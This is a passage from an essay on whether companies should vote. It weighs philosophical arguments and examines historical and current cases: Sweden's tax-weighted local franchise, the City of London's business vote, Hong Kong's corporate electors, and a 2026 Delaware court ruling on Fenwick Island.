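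Corporations have interests in an everyday sense. The Russian authorities' destruction of Yukos was bad for Yukos, and a company with a vote could oppose politicians who threaten it. But one vote would give a company very little protection, just as it gives a person very little, so the case for each person's right to vote must rest partly on something other than protecting their interests. A state that bars women from voting treats them as inferior to men, and they have reason to resent this even if their votes would not have changed any result. A company without a vote is not insulted in this way. If its shareholders feel insulted on its behalf, they can express their anger with their own votes.

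Sepinwall offers an argument that would help Hasnas here. She considers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that rights protect only interests that matter for the sake of whoever has them, and that a being without consciousness has no such interests. On that view, corporations have no rights. But she argues that moral agency also requires consciousness, so anyone who denies corporations rights for this reason can't blame them either. Her conclusion depends on that claim about agency, which List and Pettit reject. On their account, a company can be responsible because of how it performs, even if nothing matters to it for its own sake. Someone who accepts both their account of blame and Feinberg's account of interests can consistently punish BP and refuse it a vote.

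List and Pettit themselves deny that corporations should have the same rights as humans. They base this on normative individualism, the view that something is good only if it is good for individual humans or other sentient beings. Frank Hindriks (2014) appeals to the same view in response to a problem much like Hasnas's. If corporations are autonomous, they seem entitled to the rights of autonomous individuals, yet it is very hard to believe that companies, which people buy and sell every day, have a right not to be enslaved.

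Hasnas replies that normative individualism applies to blame as much as to votes. If rights for corporations must benefit individuals, then so must holding corporations responsible, and he thinks that holding them responsible doesn't. This is a fair demand for consistency, but List and Pettit can meet it. They can say that punishing BP helps oil rig workers by giving other companies a reason to take more care, and that letting BP vote would have no comparable benefit. Both claims are about consequences, and the first seems more likely to be true.

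Under both Preda's requirement and normative individualism, no company could be owed a vote, because a company has no life that can go well or badly for it, and better reasoning procedures would not give it one. A state could still grant companies a vote for people's benefit under either view, just as states let companies own property because that is useful to people. A town might do so in the hope of attracting investment, for example.

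### Counting members twice

Many people first object to corporate voting because a company's members already have votes. In an electorate of six people, three might form a club that has its own vote. If the members disagree with the three outsiders, the two sides would tie without the club's vote, but if the club votes as its members do, they win four to three.

Hasnas can use Pettit's argument for corporate autonomy to answer the objection that a corporation's vote would simply duplicate its members' votes. If a group's judgement can differ from its members', the group would occasionally vote against them. Anyone who holds a company responsible for crimes as an agent separate from its shareholders must also treat it as a separate agent when considering whether it should vote.

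This defeats the objection in its simplest form, but a better version survives. Even if the club's vote is not the members' own, they have far more control over it than anyone else does. They answer the questions from which it draws its conclusions, and they can change its procedures or dissolve it. Parents and teachers also influence other people's votes, but an adult can listen to her father and then ignore him, whereas a company cannot form a view unless some of its members take part. Members would therefore be able to affect an election through the company's ballot as well as their own.

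Double counting remains a problem, but regulation could solve it. A state could ask the people who control a company's vote to give up their own, or let them choose each year which to use. Some groups would not create the problem. If twenty foreign residents run a cooperative bakery and none of them can vote, giving the bakery a vote counts nobody twice. Someone who still thinks the bakery should have no vote needs a different reason, such as Preda's.

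### Making new voters

Another objection, which Cathal O'Madagain raised in 2010, is that the number of group agents is potentially infinite, so they could outvote humans. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, who defends corporations' right to political speech, opposes letting them vote for much the same reason. In a passage Sepinwall quotes, he points out that people can set up several companies "at the drop of a hat".

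Hasnas answers that his argument gives no votes to shell corporations, so a "voting entrepreneur" could not gain any by filing papers. He also cites census figures showing that in 2013 the United States had nearly 3.7 million corporations, not counting S corporations, a form that many small businesses use for tax reasons. About 39 per cent of the 3.7 million had no employees, and only 3,611 had more than 1,000. Since about 129 million Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, votes from the large companies would have made almost no difference nationally.

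The answer rules out shell corporations but not groups that people design to pass the test. Three people who agree to vote on reasons and then accept the conclusion those reasons support already meet most of the requirements in Pettit's example. Twenty people can form more than a million different groups of three or more, and nothing prevents them from joining several at once. The meetings would limit how many groups they could run, but they could manage a hundred, and a hundred extra votes could decide a local election.

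Large companies raise a similar difficulty even when nobody is trying to cheat. A bank may have hundreds of subsidiaries, many with their own boards, and it is unclear whether it is one agent or hundreds, which makes companies much harder to count than people. If each subsidiary has a vote, the bank can gain an extra vote by splitting a subsidiary in two.

Beckman regards multiplication as a practical problem that proper regulation could presumably avoid. A state could set a minimum size, treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one voter, or cap the share of votes that companies cast. Such rules are easy to defend if the vote is a privilege that the state grants because it is useful to people, since a legislature can then draw the line wherever it works best. They are harder to defend if agency itself confers the right, because a state that required 500 employees would have to justify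 denying the vote to a company with 499 whose board reasons just as well as those of larger companies.

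## Sweden after 1862: companies that voted in proportion to their taxes

Companies voted in Swedish local government from the 1860s until 1919. They qualified by paying local tax, and the law did not require them to be moral agents. For most of that time, a rural company that paid twice as much tax as its neighbour had twice as many votes.

### The vote as a share in the commune

Sweden had about 2,400 rural communes, or units of local government. Few had an elected council. Instead, voters met at least three times a year to decide on schools, poor relief and the taxes to pay for them. Until 1862 almost all the voters were landowners, as Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors (2021) explain in *The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education*. The 1862 Local Government Act extended the vote to everyone who paid local tax, including companies.

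In the countryside, voters had one vote for every tenth of a krona they paid in a state tax on income and property, with no upper limit. A company with an income of 10,000 kronor had 1,000 votes. People called these votes *fyrkar*, after an old coin. Widows and unmarried women could vote if they paid tax, but people with too little income or property could not. In 1871, just over 11 per cent of the population could vote locally.

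*Kommunen som bolag* ("The commune as a company"), an article by the historian Ingemar Norrlid, describes how defenders of these rules treated each taxpayer's contribution as a shareholding. In 1868 parliament's law committee argued that a commune's main business, unlike the state's, was to decide on shared expenses, so it would be unjust to let people who paid little outvote those who paid most. The committee wrote that a man should have more votes because he contributed more, not because he was richer. It also argued that people who worked from morning to night for a bare living had no time to broaden their outlook. The argument about contributions could justify giving votes to an ironworks, which the one about outlook could hardly do.

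On this view, votes came from paying tax rather than from being a member of the community. It was therefore no objection that a factory owner and his company both had votes, since each paid tax. In 1871, workers on an estate at Ekeby, in southern Sweden, complained that the authorities had given them voting rights, which came with a tax bill. The government ruled that their plots were not taxable, so they owed no tax and lost their votes.

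Critics replied that a commune is more than a way of sharing costs. A group of liberal members of parliament gave the best reason in a 1900 motion, printed in a report by the law committee (Lagutskottet 1900). They wrote that every citizen has to belong to a commune, while people can choose whether to join a company. A shareholder who dislikes the majority's decisions can sell his shares, but a farmhand without a vote still had to live with the commune's decisions about his children's school.

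According to the historian Einar Mellquist, cited by Lindgren and colleagues, the reform caused so little argument because companies were then so small and few that nobody could foresee how powerful they would become. There were only 154 joint-stock companies outside Stockholm in 1860. But Norrlid reports that most members of the farmers' estate, one of the four estates in parliament at the time, already feared that factories would outvote them, and tried unsuccessfully in 1859–60 to limit the number of votes that one rural taxpayer could have.

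### How many votes companies had

An official count in 1871 found 54 communes in which a single person or company had a majority of the votes, as Uppenberg and Olsson (2021) report in *Under the Landlord's Thumb*. In another 300, one voter had at least a quarter. By 1892 the number with a single majority voter had fallen to 44, although in one of them that voter had 98 per cent of the votes. The largest company total that Lindgren and colleagues mention is 87,974 votes, held by the industrial firm Ljusne Woxna in 1900, compared with about 50 for the average taxpayer.

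Joint-stock companies made up 0.7 per cent of rural voters in 1892 and had 13.1 per cent of the votes. By 1904 their share of the votes, before any legal limits, had reached 18.2 per cent. It was much higher in some places, such as the northern county of Västernorrland, where companies had 32 per cent of the votes in 1892.

These figures may exaggerate what companies did with their power. Many meetings seem to have reached decisions without counting votes, and Sundbärg (1904), in *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, a handbook for foreign readers, says that citizens with very many votes often chose not to use them. But Uppenberg and Olsson describe a dispute which suggests that these citizens lost little by holding back. At a meeting in Kila, in western Sweden, supporters and opponents of a dog tax stood on opposite sides of the room, and the supporters won by twelve people to eleven. The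 losers appealed, but the county governor pointed out that one of the twelve had more votes than all eleven opponents together. Someone with that many votes could let the meeting count people and demand a count of votes only when about to lose.

### Limits and the forty-step scale

Towns had a limit on votes per voter from the start. In 1869 the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, tightened it to 100 votes or one-fiftieth of the town's total, whichever was lower, and wrote in a letter that this would end the "oppressive" voting power of the big companies.

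Sweden did not limit how many votes a rural voter could have until 1900, when a law set the maximum at 5,000 votes or one-tenth of the commune's total. One reason for the delay was that local voters helped choose the county councils, which elected the upper house of parliament, so conservatives feared that a more equal local vote would make the upper house more democratic too. Sources disagree about how many communes the law affected. Uppenberg and Olsson say only 42, whereas Norrlid cites an official estimate that a limit of one-tenth would affect 1,359. The higher number fits better with the 1871 count, in which one voter had at least a tenth of the votes in 61 per cent of communes.

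The one-tenth limit also had a flaw, because officials calculated it from the total before they reduced anyone's votes. Suppose a commune had 10,000 votes and an ironworks had 9,500 of them. The law would cut the ironworks to 1,000 votes, but everyone else together had only 500, so the ironworks would keep its majority.

Parliament replaced proportional voting with a scale of 1 to 40 votes in 1907, and the scale took effect in 1909. In a rural commune, a voter had one vote for each 100 kronor of taxable income up to 1,000 kronor, and one more for each further 500 kronor, with fractions rounded up in both cases. A worker with 600 kronor of taxable income had 6 votes. A company with 10,000 kronor had 28, ten for the first 1,000 kronor and eighteen for the other 9,000. Any income above 15,500 kronor gave the maximum of 40. No voter could use more than a tenth of the commune's total votes.

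Taxable income was not the same as wages. A table in *Sweden*, a later handbook (Guinchard 1914), shows that a wage of 600 kronor gave only 2 votes, apparently because low earners could deduct part of their pay. A worker needed to earn about 1,000 kronor to have 6 votes.

| Period | Rural communes | Towns |
|---|---|---|
| 1863–1900 | One vote per tenth of a krona of state tax, no limit | One vote per krona, with a limit tightened in 1869 |
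| 1900–1909 | The same, up to 5,000 votes or a tenth of the total | No change |
| 1909–1919 | 1 to 40 votes, up to a tenth of the total | 1 to 40 votes |
| From 1919 | One vote for each adult citizen | One vote for each adult citizen |

The new scale considerably reduced the power of large taxpayers. In 1904, the 6.3 per cent of voters with the most votes held half of all votes. The Riksdag (1907) estimated that under its new scale, the top 17.2 per cent of rural voters would hold half. The same law required a two-thirds majority for borrowing and for spending on new purposes, which gave the largest taxpayers some protection as they lost votes.

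Under the new scale, a company could gain votes by splitting itself up. Ten companies with 1,000 kronor each had 100 votes between them, while one company with 10,000 kronor had 28. Proportional voting had avoided this problem because the parts would together pay the same tax as before, and so have the same number of votes.

### What happened when industrialists gained power

As industry grew, the number of rural communes where people and companies with non-farm income had more than half the votes rose from 206 in 1872 to 781 by 1909. Factory owners generally wanted educated workers and railways, while farmers often opposed spending on schools because they needed children to work in the fields.

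Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors have studied the effects of the new voting rules using records from about 2,400 communes. *The Political Economics of Growth, Labor Control and Coercion* (2017), which covers the 1860s to the 1910s, concludes that the rules affected schooling, railways, wages and productivity, and that landowners who stayed in power could hold back industry. A related paper, *Political Power, Resistance to Technological Change and Economic Development* (2017), reports that communes where power moved to industrialists invested more in railways, shifted away from farming faster and had more productive firms.

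According to *One coin – One vote*, a thesis from the same research project, access to a railway raised a commune's real non-farm income by about 130 per cent over 30 years. But this is the effect of having a railway, not of giving industrialists votes, and some of the lines would presumably have been built without those votes.

The effect of votes is hard to separate from the effect of money, because votes depended on income. A new sawmill gave a commune both more industrial votes and more to spend. The 2021 study of schools offers the clearest solution. A commune where industry holds 52 per cent of the votes is hardly richer than one where it holds 48 per cent, but industry can outvote everyone else only in the first. If voting power matters, outcomes should therefore change when industry's share passes about half.

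The study compared annual school spending in 2,193 communes between 1881 and 1909. While landowners had the majority, spending hardly varied with the share of votes held outside farming. Once that share passed half, spending rose with it. The communes showed no sign of diverging before their votes shifted, which makes it less likely that another difference between them explains the result.

Lindgren and colleagues estimate that spending was 90 to 120 per cent higher where non-farming interests had all the votes than where landowners had a majority. This looks like an overestimate, because their equation measures the effect of a 100-point rise in the non-farming share of votes above 50 per cent, and the share can rise only 50 points from there. On that reading, the same estimates imply an increase of roughly 40 to 50 per cent, which is still large.

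Not everyone agrees that landowners held schools back. *Elites and the Expansion of Education in 19th-century Sweden* (2016) concludes that elites were not always a barrier to elementary schooling. However, it uses figures from a single year, 1871. The later study follows communes over nearly three decades, so it can better distinguish cause from coincidence.

The findings give some support to the idea that a state might let companies vote because doing so benefits people. But the non-farming group also included shopkeepers and wage earners, so nobody has measured the effect of the companies' votes alone. The studies also use rule by landowners as the comparison. Equal suffrage might have led to as many schools or more, since labourers also had children.

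### Landlords and their tenants' votes

The 1862 Act contained one safeguard against large landowners. The vote attached to leased land went to the tenant instead of the landlord. Nobles in parliament later cited this rule to argue that no other limit was necessary.

Many landlords ignored the ban on reserving their tenants' votes for themselves. Uppenberg and Olsson examined leases from 13 manors in 20 communes in Scania, in the far south, and found that landlords had illegally reserved some or all of these votes in 17 of the communes. Lars Trulsson, a former farmhand, signed a lease in 1860 that gave his landlord "all voting rights connected to the homestead". He signed the same clause again in 1878, when it had been illegal for fifteen years.

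In 1882 a meeting in Edsbro, north of Stockholm, voted on whether the commune should buy shares in a railway. The meeting refused to count the Schebo ironworks' votes for land that the company had leased out. The company replied that it had no tenants and that it had in any case reserved the tenants' votes for itself, but it lost its appeal.

The leases come from manors, and for closer study Uppenberg and Olsson chose five communes where one landlord owned more than 80 per cent of the land. These places were not typical, since most Swedish landowners had small farms, but they show why legal vote totals can understate a landlord's power. In Näs, Baron Nils Trolle owned 95 per cent of the land and stayed away from meetings. When his bailiff announced that the baron did not think his tenants should build a new road, the meeting rejected the road. In 1898 the parish priest proposed adding the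 baron's family name to the commune's, and it became Trollenäs.

### The end of voting by tax

Parliament agreed to universal and equal suffrage on 18 December 1918. According to the Riksdag's *The fight for the right to vote*, every adult citizen, man or woman, had one vote in the local elections of spring 1919. Companies are not citizens, so they lost their votes, although they still had to pay tax. Equal suffrage in elections to the lower house of parliament took longer because it required constitutional amendments in 1919 and 1921.

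Historians date the old system slightly differently because they describe different parts of it. The Act dates from March 1862, and communes began to work under it in 1863. Lindgren and colleagues say that parliament added proportional voting in 1863, while Uppenberg and Olsson treat it as part of the original Act. Accounts that end the system in 1909 refer to strictly proportional voting, and those that end it in 1919 include the forty-step scale. Companies could vote for the whole period, about 56 years.

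The idea that voters should support themselves financially lasted longer. Adults who lived on poor relief could not vote until 1945. Since 1976, foreigners have been able to vote in local elections after living in the municipality for three years.

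## The City of London and Hong Kong: companies that vote through people they appoint

Swedish companies lost their tax-weighted votes in 1919, but organisations still have a formal role in elections in the City of London and Hong Kong. A City firm appoints some of its workers as voters, and they vote as they like. In Hong Kong, many companies have a vote of their own, which a representative the company appoints casts for it.

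### The City's formula

The City of London, also called the Square Mile, is London's historic financial district. Its local council, the City of London Corporation, is a public authority, not a business. It runs its own police force and looks after places well outside the City, including Hampstead Heath and Epping Forest, as Wright explains in *Limited competition in City of London elections this year*.

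Parliament abolished non-residents' votes in other council areas in 1969 but kept them in the City, according to the BBC's *The City*. The City's business voters were then sole traders and partners in firms, who voted in their own names. A bank that was a limited company had no voters. The *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002* changed this by letting each "qualifying body" appoint voters. A qualifying body is a company or other organisation, apart from an ordinary partnership, that occupies premises in the City as owner or tenant. Charities, churches and hospitals can qualify, but government departments cannot.

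The number of voters depends on how many people work at the premises. An office with up to five staff has one voter. A larger office has one for every five staff up to 50, and one more for every 50 staff beyond that. Remainders don't count, so an office of nine has one voter.

A firm with 45 staff can appoint 9 voters, one for every five staff. A firm with 1,000 staff can appoint 29, with 10 for the first 50 staff and 19 for the other 950.

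| Staff in the office | Voters | Staff per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 9 | 5 |
| 150 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 34.5 |
| 10,000 | 209 | 47.8 |

The firm of 45 has about seven times as many voters per worker as the firm of 1,000. Large employers can gain a few more voters by splitting their staff between offices, because a firm can appoint voters separately for each office if the offices are not physically linked, according to the BBC. Two offices of 500 people each have 38 voters between them, nine more than one office of 1,000.

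The formula stops the biggest banks from outvoting small businesses and also protects residents. More than 678,000 people work in the Square Mile and 8,600 live there, according to the City of London Corporation's *City of London elects Members to shape Square Mile's future* (2025). If every employer could appoint one voter for every five staff, there could be more than 130,000 worker voters.

### How employers choose voters

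Most appointees must have spent the whole of the previous year working in the City for the organisation that appoints them. People who have worked there longer can qualify in other ways, for example after five years with the same employer, even if they have since moved to an office elsewhere. The Act treats directors as working at the firm's City office, so a firm can appoint a board member who rarely visits it.

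Workers appointed by firms vote by secret ballot. In *The ward lists of the City of London* (2024), Democracy Club, a non-profit that publishes election information, stresses that the voters are the workers, not the firms. Nobody may vote twice in the City's elections, but a City worker who lives in Kent can also vote in council elections there.

An employer cannot take the vote back during the year. The City's annual list of voters takes effect on 16 February and lasts twelve months, even if a voter changes jobs. If a bank dismissed a clerk at the end of February, she could still vote in a March election. But her registration would lapse the following February, and the bank would not have to replace her with someone who shared her opinions. Because the main elections usually take place every four years, an employer can choose new voters for each one.

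The Act requires an organisation's appointments to reflect the composition of its workforce "so far as is reasonably practicable". It does not specify whether this means seniority, pay, age or sex, and sets no penalty for ignoring the rule. The BBC writes that companies appoint voters "as they see fit", which is looser than the Act but may be close to what happens. A bank with 1,000 staff could give most of its 29 places to managers, who would probably vote as the bank wished without being told to. The secret ballot protects appointees from pressure but does not help staff whom the bank chose not to appoint.

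### The City's voters and the 2025 election

In 2023–24 the City had 13,748 worker voters and 6,475 resident voters. Workers made up about two-thirds of the electorate, but only about one in fifty of the City's 678,000 workers had a vote. Many employers apparently appoint fewer voters than the formula allows. If everyone worked in offices of exactly 1,000 people, employers could appoint nearly 20,000 voters, and smaller offices would raise the total.

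The City has 25 wards, and most residents live in a few of them. Democracy Club reports that in 2017 one councillor thought her ward, Coleman Street, had four residents. In such wards, worker voters effectively choose the councillors.

Many council seats are uncontested. In March 2025, 14 of the 25 wards had only as many candidates as seats, up from six in 2022, so 45 of the 100 councillors won without a vote. In the wards that were contested in 2022, turnout averaged 32.4 per cent. Chris Hayward, who chairs the council's policy committee and is in effect its political leader, was among those elected unopposed in 2025. He apologised to voters at a public meeting for the lack of choice, according to Broad Street Ward's *Wardmote* (2025). The Labour Party won seven seats, all in the residential wards of Cripplegate and Aldersgate, according to PubAffairs (2025).

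Defenders of the business vote usually argue that a council chosen only by residents would represent a tiny fraction of the people who use the City. The all-affected principle supports this argument, since the council's decisions about policing and planning affect people who work there. But the principle would equally support giving a vote to people who live next to Hampstead Heath, who don't have one.

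Other defenders appeal to the interests of business. When London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, rejected calls in 2016 to abolish the City Corporation, his spokesperson praised its "vital role representing business". But a firm and its workers can want different things. A bank might want to build a taller tower on a garden where its staff eat lunch. If the business vote exists for workers, it is hard to see why an employer whose interests conflict with theirs should decide which of them can vote.

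John McDonnell, who promised to scrap the City's system when he was Labour's shadow chancellor, called it the "last bastion of the undemocratic business vote". Abolishing it would leave workers with no say, and letting every worker vote would reduce residents to about 1 per cent of the electorate. Choosing each firm's voters by lottery from its staff would avoid both results, because it could keep the present number of voters while taking the choice away from employers.

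### Hong Kong's corporate electors

Hong Kong's Legislative Council has 90 members. Voters in ten geographical constituencies elect 20 of them, and an Election Committee with 1,500 seats chooses 40. The other 30 come from 28 functional constituencies, most of which represent an industry or profession. Hong Kong has had functional constituencies since 1985, when it was a British colony.

Individuals vote in nine functional constituencies, including those for education and law, and organisations vote in the other 19 (Electoral Affairs Commission, *Report on the 2025 Legislative Council General Election*, 2026). Hong Kong law calls these organisations corporate electors, although some are unincorporated associations. Each corporate elector has one vote, whatever its size.

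Under the Hong Kong Government's *Legislative Council Ordinance* (1997), an organisation authorises a representative "to cast its vote". The representative must be a registered voter in a geographical constituency, and therefore a permanent resident of Hong Kong. The representative must also have a substantial connection with the organisation, for example as an officer or employee, and may not represent any other organisation.

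Only the organisation's governing authority, such as its board, can appoint or replace the representative. Under the Electoral Affairs Commission's guidelines, it can do so until 14 days before the election, or until three working days before if the original representative has died or fallen seriously ill. An organisation without a representative cannot vote.

Representatives keep their own votes. In Hong Kong, most people who qualify for a functional constituency can vote twice, once there and once where they live. According to the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *Improving Electoral System (Consolidated Amendments) Bill 2021* (2021), a government briefing, a representative can cast a third vote on behalf of an organisation. A representative who also sits on the Election Committee can cast a fourth. All four votes help to elect the same legislature, whereas a City worker with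 two votes usually uses them to elect two different councils.

### What changed in 2021

Hong Kong abolished corporate voting for the 1995 election and restored it after the handover to China in 1997. Partly as a result, the number of people and organisations eligible to vote in functional constituencies fell from more than 1.1 million in 1995 to fewer than 140,000 in 1998.

In March 2021, after the mass protests of 2019, China's national legislature ordered changes to ensure that only "patriots" governed Hong Kong. The Hong Kong government argued that its opponents had used elections to enter the Legislative Council and paralyse it. The South China Morning Post's *Concession or control* reports that the changes enlarged the council from 70 seats to 90 but cut the directly elected seats from 35 to 20.

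The changes also took functional votes away from individuals. Nine constituencies, including those for catering, financial services and retail, became open only to organisations. A technology and innovation constituency, made up of research bodies, public organisations and professional associations, replaced the one for information technology. Another new constituency, Commercial (third), consists of corporate members of the Hong Kong Chinese Enterprises Association. The government also abolished a constituency open to everyone without another functional vote, so most ordinary voters lost their functional vote.

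The Election Committee changed even more. Before the change, about 250,000 people and organisations could vote for its members. Afterwards only 7,891 could, of which 5,344 were organisations, according to The Standard's *Fewer voters to elect election committee members amid electoral changes*. The education sector had 80,000 voters before the change, and Hong Kong Free Press' *No. of voters picking Hong Kong's Election Committee plunges by 97%* (2021) counted 1,725 afterwards. Only organisations could now register in that sector, so teachers lost their votes while schools and other educational bodies kept or gained theirs. The committee chooses 40 legislators, and every candidate for the legislature needs nominations from some of its members, so organisations gained influence well beyond the functional constituencies.

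The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong electoral overhaul* pointed out that individuals must be permanent residents to vote for the committee, but organisations need not be. Two arbitration centres with votes in the legal sector had directors from Beijing. American law has a similar problem distinguishing domestic companies from foreign ones. Requiring an organisation's representative in the functional constituencies to be a Hong Kong resident does not solve the problem in Hong Kong, because the people who instruct her may live elsewhere.

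### The December 2025 election

Hong Kong held its most recent legislative election on 7 December 2025. The 19 corporate constituencies elected 21 members, because the labour constituency has three seats and the others have one each.

| How members win their seats | Seats | Registered electors | Electors per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional constituencies of organisations | 21 | 8,397 | 400 |
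| Functional constituencies of individuals | 9 | 185,277 | 20,586 |
| Geographical constituencies | 20 | 4,138,992 | 206,950 |
| Election Committee | 40 | 1,466 | 37 |

By this measure, one organisation's vote was worth about as much as the functional votes of 50 individuals, or the votes of 500 people in a geographical constituency. These are averages, and the functional constituencies varied widely in size. The Electoral Affairs Commission's *Breakdown of Electors in the Final Register of Functional Constituencies* lists 1,804 organisations in wholesale and retail but only 71 in technology and innovation. Education, which also has one seat, had 74,987 individual voters.

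In such small constituencies, a few boards can decide who becomes a legislator. The Electoral Affairs Commission's *2025 Legislative Council General Election Results of Election* shows that the winner in agriculture and fisheries received 82 votes and the other candidate 79. If two representatives had switched sides, the other candidate would have won. In finance, where the result was 42 to 33, five would have had to switch.

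Turnout in the functional constituencies was 40 per cent in 2025, compared with 32 per cent in the geographical ones. Functional turnout had been 74 per cent in 2016, before the overhaul, and 32 per cent in 2021, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2021 Legislative Council election* (2022). Organisations voted at a higher rate than individuals in 2025. In the 18 corporate constituencies with one seat, valid votes equalled 69 per cent of registered organisations, compared with 36 per cent of registered voters in the nine constituencies of individuals.

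All 71 organisations in technology and innovation voted, and the winner had 65 votes to 6. China Daily (2025), a state-owned newspaper, reported that turnout in Commercial (third) had reached 100 per cent by 12.30 pm. These organisations may take voting seriously, but an absence is also much easier to notice among 71 voters than among 75,000, and many of these bodies depend on the government for money or recognition.

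Hong Kong's 2025 election is poor evidence of how companies would vote if they had a free choice. Each candidate needed nominations from every sector of the Election Committee, and an official committee then checked whether the candidate was eligible. That committee accepted every nominee, but opponents of the government had little chance of being nominated.

### Whose vote it is

Suppose a bank prefers a candidate who supports taller office towers, but the clerk it has appointed to vote prefers another candidate. In the City of London, the clerk can vote for her own choice without wronging the bank, because the vote is hers. In Hong Kong, she would be using the bank's vote against the bank's decision. The ballot is secret there too, so the bank could not easily prove how she had voted. But if it suspected her before the deadline, it could choose a more reliable representative.

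If 15 of a City firm's 29 appointees vote for one candidate and 14 for another, each has voted as an individual and the firm has not taken a side. The City therefore gives some workers a vote and lets their employers choose which ones, which is different from the kind of vote that Hasnas's argument would give companies.

Hong Kong comes closer, because a board can discuss the candidates, reach a decision and send someone to carry it out, as a group agent would. But the law does not require this. An organisation qualifies by appearing on an official list, holding a particular licence or belonging to a recognised association, and its owner may make every decision alone.

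The two systems also treat size differently. The City gives a larger employer more voters because those voters are supposed to represent its workforce, though the formula does this very unevenly. Hong Kong gives a company with ten employees the same vote as one with 10,000, which makes sense only if the voter is the company itself. Employees in Hong Kong have no say in how their company votes unless the board asks them.

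When each organisation has an equal vote, it matters which organisations are treated as separate. Hong Kong forbids one person to represent two corporate electors, but this alone does not stop one owner from controlling several companies that each appoint a different person. Many associations and companies must have operated for three years before they can register, which prevents an owner from creating such voters just before an election. But finance has only 112 registered organisations, so an owner who planned ahead would not need many companies to influence the result there.

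## Fenwick Island, Delaware: one vote for each person or entity

Fenwick Island, a beach town on Delaware's Atlantic coast, gives companies a vote in much the same way as Hong Kong does. Companies, partnerships and trusts that own property in the town can vote for its Town Council through a human they authorise. *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that one of these voters is Fenwick Shores, a 65-room hotel a block from the beach. In December 2025 the Delaware branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the town to end the practice.

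### What the charter allows

Fenwick Island has let nonresident property owners vote since Delaware's legislature, the General Assembly, incorporated it in 1953. In 2008 the General Assembly amended the town's charter so that a voting owner could be a "natural person or artificial entity". The amendment left it to the town to implement this by ordinance, which it did. The trial judge's opinion, *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island* (Karsnitz, 2026), quotes the main rules.

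An artificial entity can be a corporation, a partnership, a trust or a limited liability company (LLC). To vote, it must be a Delaware entity, own property in the town by 1 March, and register. The rules do not require it to have a business, employees or a board that meets. A Delaware company formed in February that bought a cottage that month could register and vote in the August election.

The entity votes by power of attorney, a notarised document that authorises a particular person to cast its ballot. That person must be an American citizen and at least 18 years old.

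The charter follows the principle of "one person/entity, one vote". Someone who owns three cottages has one vote, and so does a resident who also owns her home. But the charter does not clearly prevent one human from casting two ballots. Suppose Mary, the vet with a one-person company, lives in Fenwick Island, and Mary Inc. owns the cottage next door. The limit of one vote applies to each "voter", and Mary Inc. is a separate voter. Read literally, the charter lets Mary vote once for herself and once for her company. Neither Karsnitz nor the appeal briefs cite a rule that would stop her, and Karsnitz does not decide the point.

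ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2026) adds that the charter sets no minimum share of a property and no limit on how many entities can vote through the same one. If ten LLCs each owned a tenth of a cottage, they could apparently cast ten votes. The town dismisses such worries as academic speculation that ignores the charter's provisions. But something similar happened in Newark, Delaware, where a property manager cast 31 votes on behalf of companies in a 2018 referendum. This illustrates, on a small scale, the objection that people can create new voters at will. Newark later changed its rules.

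### How many votes the entities have

About 400 people live in Fenwick Island, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In October 2025 the town had 214 registered entities, which made up about 12 per cent of its voters, according to the ACLU of Delaware. That implies roughly 1,800 voters in total, more than four times the population, so well over 1,000 must be humans who own property there but live elsewhere. These nonresident humans outnumber the entities by at least five to one, but the ACLU's complaint does not challenge their right to vote.

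In the 2024 election, entities cast 109 votes, or about 23 per cent of the ballots. If the electoral roll was about the same size then as in 2025, about half of the entities voted, compared with fewer than a quarter of the humans.

In recent elections, entities cast more votes than the number separating winning and losing candidates. This does not show that they decided the result, because a winner would have lost without them only if they had favoured her over her nearest rival by more than her margin of victory. If she won by 20 votes, for example, they would have had to favour her by at least 21, as in a split of 65 to 44. Each voter can also choose several candidates, because several seats are open, so many entities may have supported both. Nobody has published evidence of how the entities voted.

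### What Karsnitz decided

Karsnitz opens his opinion of 26 May 2026 by asking, "What is a 'person?'" He calls this the question at the heart of the case and answers it with a long passage by Diogo Joao Baptista Gomes of Luxembourg from the magazine *Philosophy Now*. According to Gomes, a legal person is anyone or anything that can start legal proceedings and be subject to them, and a political person is anyone with citizenship. Both depend on recognition by institutions, whereas personhood in philosophy depends on features such as consciousness, reasoning and moral agency.

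The passage is a strange choice for a judge about to rule for the town. Gomes writes that a robot or a young child may have enough of the philosophical features to count as a person, but a corporation does not. He also treats legal and political personhood as separate, so a company could be a legal person without being a political one.

The ruling depends on a clause in Delaware's constitution: "All elections shall be free and equal." The ACLU claimed that entity voting makes the town's elections unequal through vote dilution, which makes some people's votes less effective without stopping them from voting. The town asked Karsnitz to dismiss the case before trial, and he did, ruling that the ACLU's allegations would not amount to a violation even if they were true.

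Under earlier Delaware cases, an election was "free" if nobody bribed, threatened or obstructed the voters, and the ACLU did not allege any of that. An election was "equal" if every ballot had the same influence. Karsnitz found that Fenwick Island meets this test, because a human's vote and an entity's vote count the same. By contrast, the charter of Dover, the state capital, once weighted votes on annexing land by the value of each voter's property, a scheme Delaware's Supreme Court rejected in 1974. Fenwick Shores has one vote, the same as a trust that owns a small cottage. Under Sweden's old rules, Fenwick Shores might have had hundreds.

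Karsnitz also relied on a presumption that laws passed by the General Assembly are constitutional. To overcome that presumption, he wrote, the ACLU would need clear and convincing evidence that the charter could not be valid under any circumstances. He noted that the General Assembly has allowed voting on behalf of entities elsewhere. Henlopen Acres, a nearby town, lets artificial entities that own property vote. In Wilmington, the state's largest city, corporations that own land in an area can vote on whether the city should annex it.

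The ACLU had pointed out that Delaware's election laws often refer to people, humans and citizens. Karsnitz replied that Delaware's statutes on partnerships and LLCs define "person" to include trusts, partnerships, LLCs and corporations. He also quoted a legal encyclopedia on the general tendency to treat corporations like individuals "as far as their inherent nature will permit".

At the end, Karsnitz acknowledged that some people fear large companies, "or even HAL", taking over a small town. HAL is the computer that turns against its crew in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He called such visions frightening and "the stuff of science fiction", and left the policy to legislators. The charter offers less protection against this than he may have assumed. Under the rules he quotes, a human must cast an entity's ballot but need not decide how the entity votes, which would matter if software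 ran the company.

### From legal person to voter

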